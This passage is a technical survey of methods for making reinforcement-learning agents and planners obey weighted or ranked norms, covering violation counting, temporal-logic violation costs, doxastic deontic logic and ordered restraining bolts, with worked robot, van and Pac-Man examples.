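Neufeld's 2024 paper considers graded penalties but objects that they bring back the problem of choosing the right size. This is only partly true, because a penalty equal to the count needs no further choice, and under lexicographic priority, multiplying every penalty by ten doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The hard part is deciding how much one norm matters relative to another. Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work and suggests that they could help when one norm is more important than another and the agent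 can't obey both, even though the norms don't directly contradict each other.

### Replacing the prover with a lookup table

Calling a theorem prover after every action slows down training, which can take thousands or millions of games. Many of these calls are redundant because the count depends only on the action and the labels of the current state. Taking the same action in two places on the map with the same labels always gives the same count.

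Neufeld therefore calculates all the counts before training begins. An algorithm finds the labels that appear in the norms, lists every combination of them, and runs the violation counter for each action under each combination. It stores the results in a table called the normative filter, where the agent can look up the count instead of calling the prover.

For the pacifist merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds. Running 3,000 training games took 4,542 milliseconds with the prover and 21 with the table, a reduction of about 99.5%. At that rate, the table saves more time than it took to build after about 320 games.

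The merchant is an easy case, because only two of its state labels appear in the norms: whether it is in a dangerous area and whether it is under attack. With n relevant labels and m actions, the table has

2ⁿ × m

entries. If there are ten actions, two labels require 40 entries, ten labels require 10,240, and twenty labels require about 10.5 million. Even at one millisecond per entry, a table for twenty labels would take almost three hours to build.

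Labels for positions make this much worse. The grid in the small Pac-Man game has 15 cells. One label for each cell Pac-Man could be in, one for each cell the ghost could be in, and one for the ghost being scared make 31 labels, which have more than two billion combinations. At most 450 of these could occur, since Pac-Man, for example, can't be in two cells at once. Neufeld mentions removing impossible combinations, which would be essential for norms about positions, but leaves this step out of the algorithm.

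If the norms changed, a designer could rebuild the merchant's table in half a second but would still have to retrain the agent. The learned Q-values also don't show which norm an action would break. Neufeld proposes recovering some of this information by calling the supervisor only when the agent picks an action with a recorded count above zero. The supervisor would then work out the violations for every available action in that state and save a report.

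### Penalising every violation

In a thesis, Schiehl tried to make norm-guided learning work in larger games. These require function approximation, in which the agent estimates Q-values with a formula or a neural network instead of storing each one in a table. When Neufeld combined thresholded lexicographic Q-learning with a simple form of function approximation, Pac-Man stayed in its starting position, where it could not break a norm.

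Schiehl uses a lexicographic learning method by Skalse and colleagues, which differs from Neufeld's in two ways. It treats actions as tied if their normative Q-values are within a tolerance of each other, so that task reward can decide between them. And when the agent updates its task Q-values, it considers only the later actions that its norms would leave available, whereas the update rule that Neufeld gives assumes the agent will take whichever action has the highest task Q-value, even if that action is forbidden.

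Restricting the update can change the route. Suppose a left turn leads to a junction with an unlawful shortcut worth 20 and a lawful road worth 5, while a right turn leads to a lawful road worth 10. Under the ordinary update with a γ of 0.9, the left turn is worth 18 and the right turn 9, so the van turns left, skips the unlawful shortcut, and takes the road worth 5. Under the restricted update, the left turn is worth only 4.5, so the van turns right.

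Schiehl tested the method in the small Pac-Man game, with a norm against eating the ghost. Some agents used a table and others a neural network. Schiehl trained five agents of each type for 19,000 games and tested each agent on another 1,000. The averages were:

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | Time for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, task reward only | 81.8% | 586 | 214 seconds |
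| Neural network, task reward only | 94.5% | 993 | 2,392 seconds |
| Table, norms first | 95.5% | 37 | 971 seconds |
| Neural network, norms first | 95.0% | 1.2 | 28,071 seconds |

Putting norms first did not reduce the agents' wins on average. The table-based agents won more often, which Schiehl attributes to their staying away from ghosts altogether. Four of the five neural-network agents that put norms first never ate a ghost, and the fifth ate six. Their win rates varied more, from 87.4% to 100%. Training them was slow because it involved both a neural network and constant calls to the prover.

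These results support lexicographic learning but don't show whether a penalty equal to the count is better than an all-or-nothing one. The game had only one ghost and one obligation, so the agent could never commit more than one violation in a step, and the two penalties were identical.

After 9,000 training games in a larger maze with two ghosts, the neural-network agent that put norms first won only 3% of its test games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. An agent that learned only from task reward won 17.1% and ate 1,080. These results are weak evidence about the effect of putting norms first, since neither agent had learned to play well. The agent with only task reward won 68.2% of its games when Schiehl trained it for 54,000 games. Schiehl suspects that the networks needed different settings, but testing many alternatives would have taken too much computing power.

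Schiehl also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation, using a table-based agent in a tiny maze with two ghosts, two power pellets and no food. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but if it does, it must eat the orange one, not the blue one. It starts between the power pellets. If it moves towards either pellet, it eats the ghost on that side and then loses to the other ghost. If it stands still, it loses without eating anything. When free to stand still, Pac-Man did so in every test game, giving up the 200 points it would have earned for eating a ghost. When Schiehl allowed it to move only east or west, it ate the orange ghost every time.

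The first result shows that Pac-Man didn't treat eating the orange ghost as making up for breaking the ban. The second shows that it chose one violation over two. This test is easier than the merchant's because both ghosts were worth the same, so Pac-Man gave up no points by eating the orange one, whereas the merchant had to hand over its goods.

Schiehl's penalty is the same for every violation. Some violations may deserve heavier punishment than others, so the thesis proposes future research in which the supervisor assigns weights to norms.

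## Weighing norms against each other by violation cost

Schiehl left the weights to future research, but an earlier method by Kasenberg and Scheutz already used them. For every time step in which the agent sets a norm aside, the method adds that norm's weight to a total, and the agent minimises the expected total. With suitable weights, a van could take a private road to avoid a crowded school crossing, a detour that the normative supervisor would block.

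Kasenberg and Scheutz begin with the problems that conflicting norms cause for older methods. In standard deontic logic, two obligations that an agent can't fulfil together imply that everything is obligatory, a result logicians call normative explosion. Probabilistic planners choose the policy most likely to satisfy every requirement, but if the requirements conflict, every policy has zero probability of satisfying them all. A robot that must keep all rooms clean while somebody keeps making messes can't succeed, so by this measure diligent cleaning is no better than staying on the charging dock. Kasenberg and Scheutz want the agent to suspend the least important norms for the shortest possible time and obey the rest.

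### Norms as formulas about time

They write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not". G p means p is true now and at every later step. F p means p is true now or at some later step, and X p means p is true at the next step. The formula p U q means p stays true until q becomes true.

Their example is a vacuum robot that looks after two rooms while a person wanders between them. The robot has a battery, which it can recharge at a dock, and a stock of "health", which it can't replenish. Some messes damage the robot when it vacuums them, and some injure people who walk in. The robot has four norms, shown here with slightly simplified formulas:

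| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Don't get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow injuries | G ¬injured | 40,000 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬talk U ¬talking) | 5 |

In the last formula, "talk" refers to the robot and "talking" to the person. None of the formulas contains a symbol for obligation. Each describes what the agent should make true, and Neufeld and colleagues hold that no such formula can faithfully represent an obligation.

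To plan with a formula, the agent must track at each step whether it is still on course to satisfy the formula. It does this with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the environment's labels at each step and updates its state. The automaton for the cleaning norm needs only two states, which we can call "intact" and "broken". It starts in "intact" and stays there as long as the rooms are clean. At the first step when a room is dirty, it moves to "broken" and stays there permanently.

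Kasenberg and Scheutz use deterministic Rabin automata, which can also handle norms about what happens again and again. Each automaton has pairs of sets of states. A run satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, the automaton visits the states in the first set only finitely often and some state in the second set infinitely often. For the cleaning norm, "broken" belongs to the first set and "intact" to the second.

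Other norms need an automaton because the right action depends on the past. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a care robot that should help a person if and only if the person's last signal was a request for care. The person signals only occasionally, and the environment's state does not record earlier signals. The automaton's state records them by changing when the person consents and changing back when the person withdraws consent.

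### Paying to suspend a norm

Once the automaton for the cleaning norm is in the "broken" state, the formula gives the robot no reason to clean up. Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by letting the agent suspend norms. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action, such as vacuuming, and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton reads the new labels as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

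Suppose the floor is dirty for three steps and clean afterwards. By suspending the cleaning norm three times, the robot keeps the automaton in "intact". With a discount factor of 0.99, it pays

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701

Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, gives an equivalent definition. A run's violation cost for one norm is the discounted size of the smallest set of time steps one would have to delete so that the remaining steps satisfy the norm. The total violation cost is the weighted sum of these costs over all norms.

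The agent works out its policy before it acts:

1. A program translates each norm into an automaton.
2. The planner combines the environment with all the automata. One state of this product might be "robot in Room 1, battery at 6, puddle on the floor, all norms intact". One action might be "wait, suspend the cleaning norm, keep the others".
3. The planner finds the regions of the product where the agent can remain forever while satisfying every automaton's acceptance condition.
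4. It calculates the lowest expected violation cost from each state, first within these regions and then for the states that lead to them.
5. It keeps the actions that achieve this lowest cost and discards the others.

The fourth step uses value iteration, which starts with rough estimates and repeatedly improves them:

V(x) ← min [ weights of the suspended norms + γ · expected V(x′) ]

Here x is a state of the product, x′ is the next state, and the minimum covers every combination of an ordinary action and keep-or-suspend choices. Outside the acceptable regions, the estimates start at the cost of suspending every norm forever. For the robot's four norms, that cost is 40,206 / (1 − 0.99), or about 4.02 million.

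The third step keeps the agent from endlessly putting off what a norm requires. Suppose a norm requires a robot to return to its dock repeatedly. No single step breaks this norm, so a robot that only minimised violation cost could put off docking forever without incurring any. Kasenberg and Scheutz first suggest having the agent occasionally take a random action, so that it eventually visits every state it needs to. In practice, they got better results by restricting the agent to the actions with the lowest violation cost and then searching again for acceptable regions among those. This was enough in every environment they tried.

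The agent chooses whether to keep or suspend a norm before it sees the outcome of its action. If the robot keeps the cleaning norm and the person then drops something, the automaton ends up in "broken" through bad luck. After every step, the agent therefore works out which states the automaton could be in under all the keep-or-suspend choices it could have made, given what has actually happened. It then adopts the state with the lowest sum of past cost and expected future cost. In this example, the robot treats the unlucky step as a suspension, incurs a cost of 1, and goes on cleaning.

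Reinterpretation can also understate a violation. Kasenberg and colleagues justify skipping steps by assuming that a long violation is worse than a short one, which is true of the cleaning norm but not always of norms that an event triggers. Suppose the care robot neglects a person for ten steps after a request for care. Suspending the norm at each of those steps costs about 9.5 times its weight. Suspending it only at the moment of the request costs about as much as one step, because the automaton then never records the request. The violation cost is the lower of the two, so ten steps of neglect count as no worse than one, and the robot carries on as if there had been no request.

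The planner outputs a set of permitted actions for each state, and a second algorithm can choose among them to pursue reward, which gives the norms lexicographic priority. However, the environments that Kasenberg and Scheutz tested contain no reward, so their results don't show how much choice the norms would leave to the second algorithm. A robot with a cleaning duty it can never completely fulfil probably wouldn't often have more than one permitted action, since most of its choices affect how soon the floor is clean.

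Unlike the learning methods, this method plans with a known model, so the agent must have the transition probabilities in advance, along with the formulas and weights. The product also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of keep and suspend for every ordinary action, and twenty give more than a million. The automata multiply the number of states in the same way. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method becomes intractable even for moderately large sets of norms, and suggest looking for heuristics to pick out the norms likely to matter.

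### What the vacuum robot does

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner in four simulated situations. In the first, the robot has only the cleaning norm. The person moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step and makes a mess with probability 0.2. The robot can't always keep the rooms clean, and it must recharge or its battery will run out for good. It vacuums for as long as it can, then suspends the norm while it charges, because a short lapse has a lower violation cost than a permanent one.

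The other three situations bring in conflicts between norms:

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | Waits | 2.97 | Vacuums it | 200 |
| Broken glass that damages the robot and injures people | Vacuums it | 200 | Leaves it for one step | At least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and a person on the phone whom the robot can warn | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuums it | 200 |

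If the other room has a mess, the robot cleans it while waiting for the puddle to evaporate. Leaving broken glass for one step has a violation cost of 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,000 for the chance that the person walks in. Damage to the robot has a violation cost of only 200, so the robot cleans up the glass despite the damage.

The third conflict involves all four norms. The robot needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Once the person knows about the glass, the glass is no longer a danger to anyone, so the robot leaves it on the floor to avoid damaging itself. The floor then stays dirty forever, at a cost of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

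These decisions match what most people would probably want, but Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves, and four situations in a two-room simulation are a proof of concept. The phone call also shows how much depends on the discount factor. Nearly all of the 103.96 comes from the permanently dirty floor, and that part changes sharply with γ:

| Discount factor | Dirty floor forever | Warn and leave the glass | Vacuum the glass | Cheaper option |
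|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 13.6 | 200 | Warn |
| 0.99 | 100 | 103.96 | 200 | Warn |
| 0.995 | 200 | 203.98 | 200 | Vacuum |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,004 | 200 | Vacuum |

At 0.999, the robot would sacrifice some of its health to clean the floor and would have no reason to interrupt the call. The weights are the same in every row, so a designer who says that damage matters 200 times as much as a dirty floor has set only how one step of each compares. The discount factor, which Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced to keep the total finite, determines how a single instance of damage compares with a floor that stays dirty. They have doubts about discounting and suggest that some hybrid of it and its alternatives might work better.

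Under the cleaning norm, several messes also count the same as one. If the robot leaves the glass on the floor, the rooms are never all clean again, so further messes add nothing to the violation cost and the robot has no reason to vacuum them. The test couldn't reveal this because the person in that situation makes no new messes.

### Learning the weights from behaviour

Weights such as 200 and 40,000 are hard to justify individually. Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer weights from behaviour instead. Their algorithm takes a set of norms and a record of how someone acted, and calculates how important each norm seems to have been to that person.

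As Kasenberg explains, the algorithm searches for the weights that bring the cost-minimising policy as close as possible to the observed one. It measures the distance by relative entropy, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as they diverge. It uses gradient descent to adjust the weights in small steps that reduce this distance.

Observing behaviour can reveal only the ratios between weights, and often only a range for each ratio. In both situations with broken glass, a robot that gave injuries a weight of 4,000 would act the same as one that gave them a weight of 40,000. Someone who has never had to choose between two norms provides no evidence about which matters more. The method also copies the priorities of the people observed, whether good or bad.

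Kasenberg and Scheutz also studied how to learn the norms themselves. Their algorithm searches for short formulas that the observed person violates much less than someone acting at random would. The comparison with random behaviour rules out formulas that are true whatever one does. The search produces a set of candidates, some shorter and some a better fit to the behaviour, and someone still has to choose among them.

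A more common approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour. Kasenberg and colleagues tried it on the care robot. In each of 500 trials, the learner watched 30 demonstrations of correct behaviour and then did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps. It failed because its reward could depend only on the current state, which doesn't include whether the person last asked for care or refused it. Adding that information to the state would fix the problem, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer would have to know the norm already to see that the information matters.

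### Counting objects and adding priorities

The formula for clean rooms assigns the same cost to one dirty room as to two. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) introduces violation enumeration language, which can distinguish such cases. It extends linear temporal logic with statements about objects, and the designer can mark a variable as "costly". The cost of a rule is then the number of objects for which the rule fails.

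Their example is a robot that shops for its owner in a store with a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both, but the robot has enough money for only one. It has two rules:

⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

⟨o⟩. F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The angle brackets mark o as costly. The first rule forbids leaving the store with an object the robot hasn't bought, and each stolen object adds 1 to its cost. The second requires the robot to leave with as many objects as it can, and each object left behind adds 1.

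| What the robot does | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one object | 0 | 1 |
| Buys one object and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

Every rule has a priority as well as a weight. The robot adds up weighted costs only among rules with the same priority, so avoiding lower-priority violations, however many, can't justify a higher-priority one. The ban on stealing has the higher priority here, so it eliminates the second row. The first row then ranks above the third under the shopping rule. The robot buys the glasses and leaves, though buying the watch would have been just as good.

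Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, explain why they don't use weights alone. A designer could imitate a priority by giving the important rule a weight greater than the sum of all the lesser ones, but may not know how many objects the robot will meet, and so how large that weight must be. Suppose the robot could get everything on a shelf by telling the shopkeeper one lie. If lying has a weight of 10 and each missing object a weight of 1, the robot stays honest when the shelf holds nine objects and lies when it holds eleven. Giving honesty a separate, higher priority keeps the robot honest however many objects there are. The designer can also place an ordinary reward below all the rules, such as a small penalty for each step, so that the robot takes the shortest of the routes that satisfy the rules equally well.

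The 2020 planner also stops adding a cost at each time step. It adds one undiscounted cost for each rule that a run fails to satisfy, or one for each object if the rule has a costly variable. This avoids the problem with the phone call, where the discount factor reversed the decision. The method suits a shopping trip, which ends when the robot leaves the store, but it would suit the vacuum robot badly, because the first mess would incur the full cost of the cleaning norm and the robot would have no reason to clean afterwards. The planner also excludes norms about recurring events, and its running time still grows exponentially with the number of rules.

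Explicit rules let the robot answer questions about its choices. If the owner asks why it didn't leave with everything, the planner adds "leave with everything" as a temporary rule above all the others and finds the best run that obeys it. In that run, the robot buys the watch and steals the glasses. The robot can then answer that leaving with everything would have broken a more important rule, and name that rule if asked. This method works only in environments without chance events, because it compares the robot's actual run with a single alternative.

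Kasenberg and colleagues tested these explanations on 89 people recruited online, who each rated five dialogues on a five-point scale. Some saw the full explanations, some saw vague ones, and others saw the rules in a stilted word-for-word translation of the formulas. People who read the full explanations found the robot easier to understand than either of the other groups did. They also trusted it more than the stilted group did, but the difference in trust between them and the vague group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The later paper cautions that the study tested the wording more than the algorithm behind it. Participants also weren't asked whether they agreed with how the robot ranked its rules.

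*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a related system in which users can talk to the robot to add a rule, remove one, or ask what the robot would have done under different rules. A new rule automatically takes priority over older ones. This makes corrections convenient, but a casual instruction to bring home a newspaper would outrank the ban on stealing. Kasenberg and colleagues propose that the robot could show how it would behave with the new rule at different priorities and ask which the user prefers. They also suggest making some moral norms impossible to remove.

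### When the agent may be wrong about the facts

The planners described so far have information about where they are and which norms apply. A car that can't detect whether a cyclist is beside it lacks some of this information. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a way to weigh norms in such cases. Its logic can express both what is true and what an agent believes ("doxastic" means concerned with belief).

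The logic derives the plain obligation O r from a conditional obligation O(r | e) when e is true, and it treats a prohibition F(r | c) the same way. An agent can be subject to both O r and F r without contradiction, so a dilemma doesn't make everything obligatory. The logic also avoids an old puzzle in standard deontic logic, where an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Obligations here can concern only simple statements, so the second obligation can't be expressed.

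To choose an action, the agent adds up the weights of the norms it would violate. This looks like Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost, but it covers a single decision, so there is no discounting. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish the objective cost, which depends on the actual facts, from the subjective cost, which is the highest cost the decision could have in any situation compatible with the agent's beliefs.

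In their example, an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. One norm, with a weight of 1, requires the car to move right for emergency vehicles. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids moving right when a cyclist is there. The car has information about the emergency vehicle but not about whether there is a cyclist.

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Subjective cost |
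|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car stays where it is. This is also the objectively best decision if there is a cyclist, but if there isn't, the car blocks the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because the possible situations may not be equally likely, which would make a simple average arbitrary. If the car had a probability p that the cyclist was there, it could use expected cost, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner does. Moving right would then cost 2p, and the car would move whenever p was below one half. Under the worst-case rule, the car stays in place even if the chance is one in a million, as long as it can't rule the cyclist out.

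The two costs always agree if the agent's beliefs about the facts are true and a requirement that Engesser and Ciabattoni call locality holds. Locality means roughly that the agent knows which norms exist and that the conditions of those norms refer only to its own beliefs. In their rewritten example, which meets both requirements, the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it can't rule one out. Each norm has a weight of 1. For a car that is unsure about the cyclist, staying costs 0 and moving right costs 1, whether or not a cyclist is there.

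Norms of this kind are easier to follow because an agent can always tell whether they apply, but they also change what counts as a violation. Under the original norms, a car that stays put when there is no cyclist violates a norm, and a designer who sees the violation might install a better sensor. Under the rewritten norms, the car still blocks the emergency vehicle but commits no violation.

Locality also makes the problem suitable for existing software. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that an agent can translate it in polynomial time into weighted partial MaxSAT, a problem in which some conditions must hold and others can be broken for a penalty. A solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. Each norm becomes a breakable condition whose penalty is the norm's weight. The translation stays small even with many norms, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz's product grows exponentially.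 But the translation handles only one decision at a time, and MaxSAT problems can take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or measured its performance.

Summed weights handle contrary-to-duty obligations almost automatically, as a plain count does. The brutal murder has a higher total than the gentle one for any positive weights. Exceptions require more care, because the designer has to give a specific norm a higher weight than the general norm it overrides. When many norms interact, Engesser and Ciabattoni say only that the designer must choose weights that produce the intended priorities.

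## Ranking norms and deriving their penalties from the ranking

Most people would agree that running a red light is worse than driving on a private road, but few could say whether it is 5 or 50 times worse. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner needs a number like this for every norm. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) ask the designer only to rank the norms. An algorithm then works out how large each penalty must be for a trained agent to respect the ranking. They call a ranked set of norms an ordered normative restraining bolt, after the device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient.

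The designer writes the norms in linear temporal logic, so the method has to answer an old objection to using this logic for obligations.

### Can temporal logic express an obligation?

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, makes the objection with a fictional Privacy Act:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it makes up for the violation.
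- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction makes up for collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information also broke the law, and nothing makes up for that violation. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

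Translating the act into temporal logic in the obvious way gives a different answer. A ban on collecting personal information becomes G ¬personal, "the company never collects it". A permission is the absence of a ban, so permission to collect becomes ¬G ¬personal, which is equivalent to F personal, "the company collects it at some point". The company did collect it, so the formula for permission is true, the ban on collecting medical information no longer applies, and the company's behaviour satisfies every formula.

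The translation fails because its formulas describe only what happens, and doing something doesn't make it permitted. Governatori concedes that the example defeats one translation, not the logic itself. Someone could list all the lawful courses of events and write formulas to fit them, but they would have to do the legal reasoning first.

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) accept that no formula of this logic states an obligation. They instead use formulas to describe violations and attach a penalty to each violation. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a requirement whose breach necessarily brings a sanction.

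In the Privacy Act, the violation formula for medical information would be F (medical ∧ ¬courtOrder), which correctly identifies the company as a violator. The act's third section doesn't mention court orders, so the designer has to work out that the permission depends on one, which is the kind of reasoning Governatori had in mind. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic could derive this dependence from the act's rules. Violation formulas therefore avoid the paradox but require more work from the designer.

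### Writing violations as formulas

A violation specification is a temporal-logic formula that becomes true when the agent violates a given norm. Neufeld and colleagues write one for each of three kinds of obligation. These are examples for the courier's van:

| Kind | Norm | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Stop when the light is red | F (red ∧ ¬stop) |
| Deadline | Once a parcel is loaded, deliver it before noon | F (loaded ∧ (¬delivered U noon)) |
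| Maintenance | After entering a school zone, drive slowly until leaving it | F (enter ∧ (¬leave U ¬slow)) |

The second formula becomes true if the parcel is still in the van at noon. The third becomes true if the van stops driving slowly before it leaves the zone.

Permissions work as exceptions whose reward cancels the penalty. In one test, the travelling merchant from Neufeld's earlier experiments must not extract wood from trees, but may if it has none. The ban has the specification F (atTree ∧ extract) and a penalty of 100. The exception, F (atTree ∧ extract ∧ ¬hasWood), has a reward of 100. The first time the merchant extracts wood, both formulas apply and the total is zero. Any further extraction brings only the penalty. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

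A program turns each formula into an automaton, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, and the agent's state includes the current state of every automaton. When an automaton reaches its final state, the agent receives the penalty in addition to its task reward. The automata fit into lookup tables, so training doesn't involve a theorem prover.

### Why compliance earns no reward

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original restraining bolt, which uses rewards instead of penalties. The designer describes the desired behaviour in formulas, and the agent earns extra reward for satisfying them. When Neufeld and colleagues tried this with conditional norms, their agent moved in circles to prolong the game.

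The merchant complies with "if you are at a tree, do not extract" at every step when it isn't at a tree. It therefore earns the reward for nearly everything it does, even when it does nothing useful, and it earns more reward in a longer game.

Neufeld and colleagues work through a small example with a rock, a tree and a dangerous area. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. It starts in the dangerous area and can do one of three things:

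- It can fight its way out, take ore from the rock and go to market, which takes ten steps.
- It can do the same but also take wood from the tree, which violates the norm.
- It can stay and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, after which it loses 50 points.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the compliance reward must exceed 103.1 points per step, or the merchant will take the wood. It must also be below 60.0, or the merchant will stay in the dangerous area. No reward meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the merchant's main task.

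A penalty has only the lower limit. The totals below are for a reward or penalty of 110 points:

| What the merchant does | Reward for each compliant step | Penalty for each violation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only ore to market | 791.8 | 75.4 |
| Takes ore and wood to market | 787.3 | 70.9 |
| Stays in the dangerous area | 863.2 | −10.3 |

Raising the penalty further would lower only the second row, because the merchant violates the norm in no other case.

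### Counting repeated violations

An automaton that reaches its final state stays there, as the vacuum robot's did after the robot broke the cleaning norm. After running one red light, the van would therefore receive the penalty at every later step whether or not it stopped at lights, so it would gain nothing by stopping.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For immediate and deadline obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, since the obligation is still in force. A van that speeds for three steps in a school zone thus commits three violations. If the automaton returned to its initial state instead, it would lose the record that the van is in the zone, and the second and third steps would go unpunished.

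The reset can also make the penalty too small. A missed deadline counts as one violation, after which the automaton waits for the next parcel. A parcel that arrives five minutes late therefore counts the same as one that never arrives, unless the designer adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to deliver late parcels quickly.

In the 2024 experiments, the "pacifist" merchant behaved as it had with violation counting. It unloaded its goods in the dangerous area it had to cross and avoided the other one. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area too, because the penalty for danger would have been the same whether or not it did.

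The penalties in that test were 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload. In another test, a penalty of 50 made the merchant take a shorter, less profitable route to reach the market before sundown. Neufeld and colleagues found all these penalties by trial and error, and had no guarantee that a given set would lead the agent to minimise violations.

### One objective for each norm

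The 2025 paper replaces trial and error with a calculation. It treats each norm as a separate objective, so the agent learns one set of Q-values for its task and another for every norm. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + r₁ · Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N · Q_N(s, a)

Here Q is the task Q-value, Qᵢ is the Q-value for norm i, and rᵢ is that norm's penalty. The agent receives −1 on objective i whenever it violates norm i, so a policy that maximizes the expected discounted total for that objective minimizes the expected discounted count of violations of norm i. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if it does this for every norm at once, and prove that one exists if every state has an action that is best for all the norms. This guarantee is stronger than the one for norm-guided learning in Neufeld's other 2024 paper, where a step with three violations counted as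 one violation.

In a dilemma, no policy is best for every norm. The car on the one-way street can't minimise both its wrong-way driving and its use of private roads. The designer's ranking then determines the target, which Neufeld and colleagues call a prioritised compliance policy:

1. Of all policies, keep those with the fewest expected discounted violations of the highest-ranked norm.
2. Of these, keep those with the fewest for the second norm.
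3. Continue in the same way down to the lowest-ranked norm.

At least one policy provably always remains. The remaining policies all have the same expected violations of each norm, so the agent can choose the one with the most task reward.

Priority is lexicographic among the norms as well as between norms and reward. If the ban on running red lights ranks above the ban on private roads, the van will enter any number of private roads to avoid running one red light. An ordered bolt requires a complete ranking, whereas Kasenberg's later planner allows several rules at the same level. Neufeld and colleagues say they could extend the ordered bolt to some incomplete rankings.

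An agent could apply the ranking directly at each choice, as in norm-guided learning. Neufeld and colleagues prefer to add everything into one sum because ordinary Q-learning can then find the best policy. But a sum preserves the ranking only if the penalties are large enough.

### Do large enough penalties always exist?

The method for finding them comes from Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. They call an environment ethical if its rewards ensure that an agent learns to behave ethically while pursuing its own goal. They reward praiseworthy acts as well as punishing violations.

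In their example, garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw it at another agent, push it aside harmlessly, or push it to a bin. It loses 10 points for throwing it and earns 10 for binning it. These ethical points are multiplied by a weight and added to the reward for reaching its destination quickly. Allowing for discounting, the totals are:

| What the agent does | Task reward | Ethical points | Best when the weight is |
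|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | Below 0.24 |
| Moves it harmlessly | 2.27 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts it in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

At a weight of 0.71, the agent learned to use the bin.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists in a finite environment if some policy is fully ethical. Any unethical policy has a lower ethical total than a fully ethical one, so a large enough weight makes it worse overall. Only finitely many policies need checking, so the largest weight needed for any of them is enough for all.

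Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the proof to several ranked values. For two objectives, the weight of the higher one must exceed the largest value of

(what a policy gains on the lower objective) / (what it loses on the higher one)

The same calculation gave the minimum penalty of about 4.42 points that kept the van from rushing. With more than two objectives, the proof combines the lower ones into a single weighted objective and then finds a weight for the next higher objective.

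The proof assumes that the whole environment is known and finite, so it does not contradict the shop example from Kasenberg's later work, in which no fixed weight on honesty was safe because the robot might meet any number of objects. If the shop added more objects, the designer would need to compute the weights again.

### Finding the policies worth comparing

Even a small environment has far too many policies to check individually. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, provide a way to find the ones that matter. They illustrate it with guinea pigs in a maze that has four stashes of food:

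| Location | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
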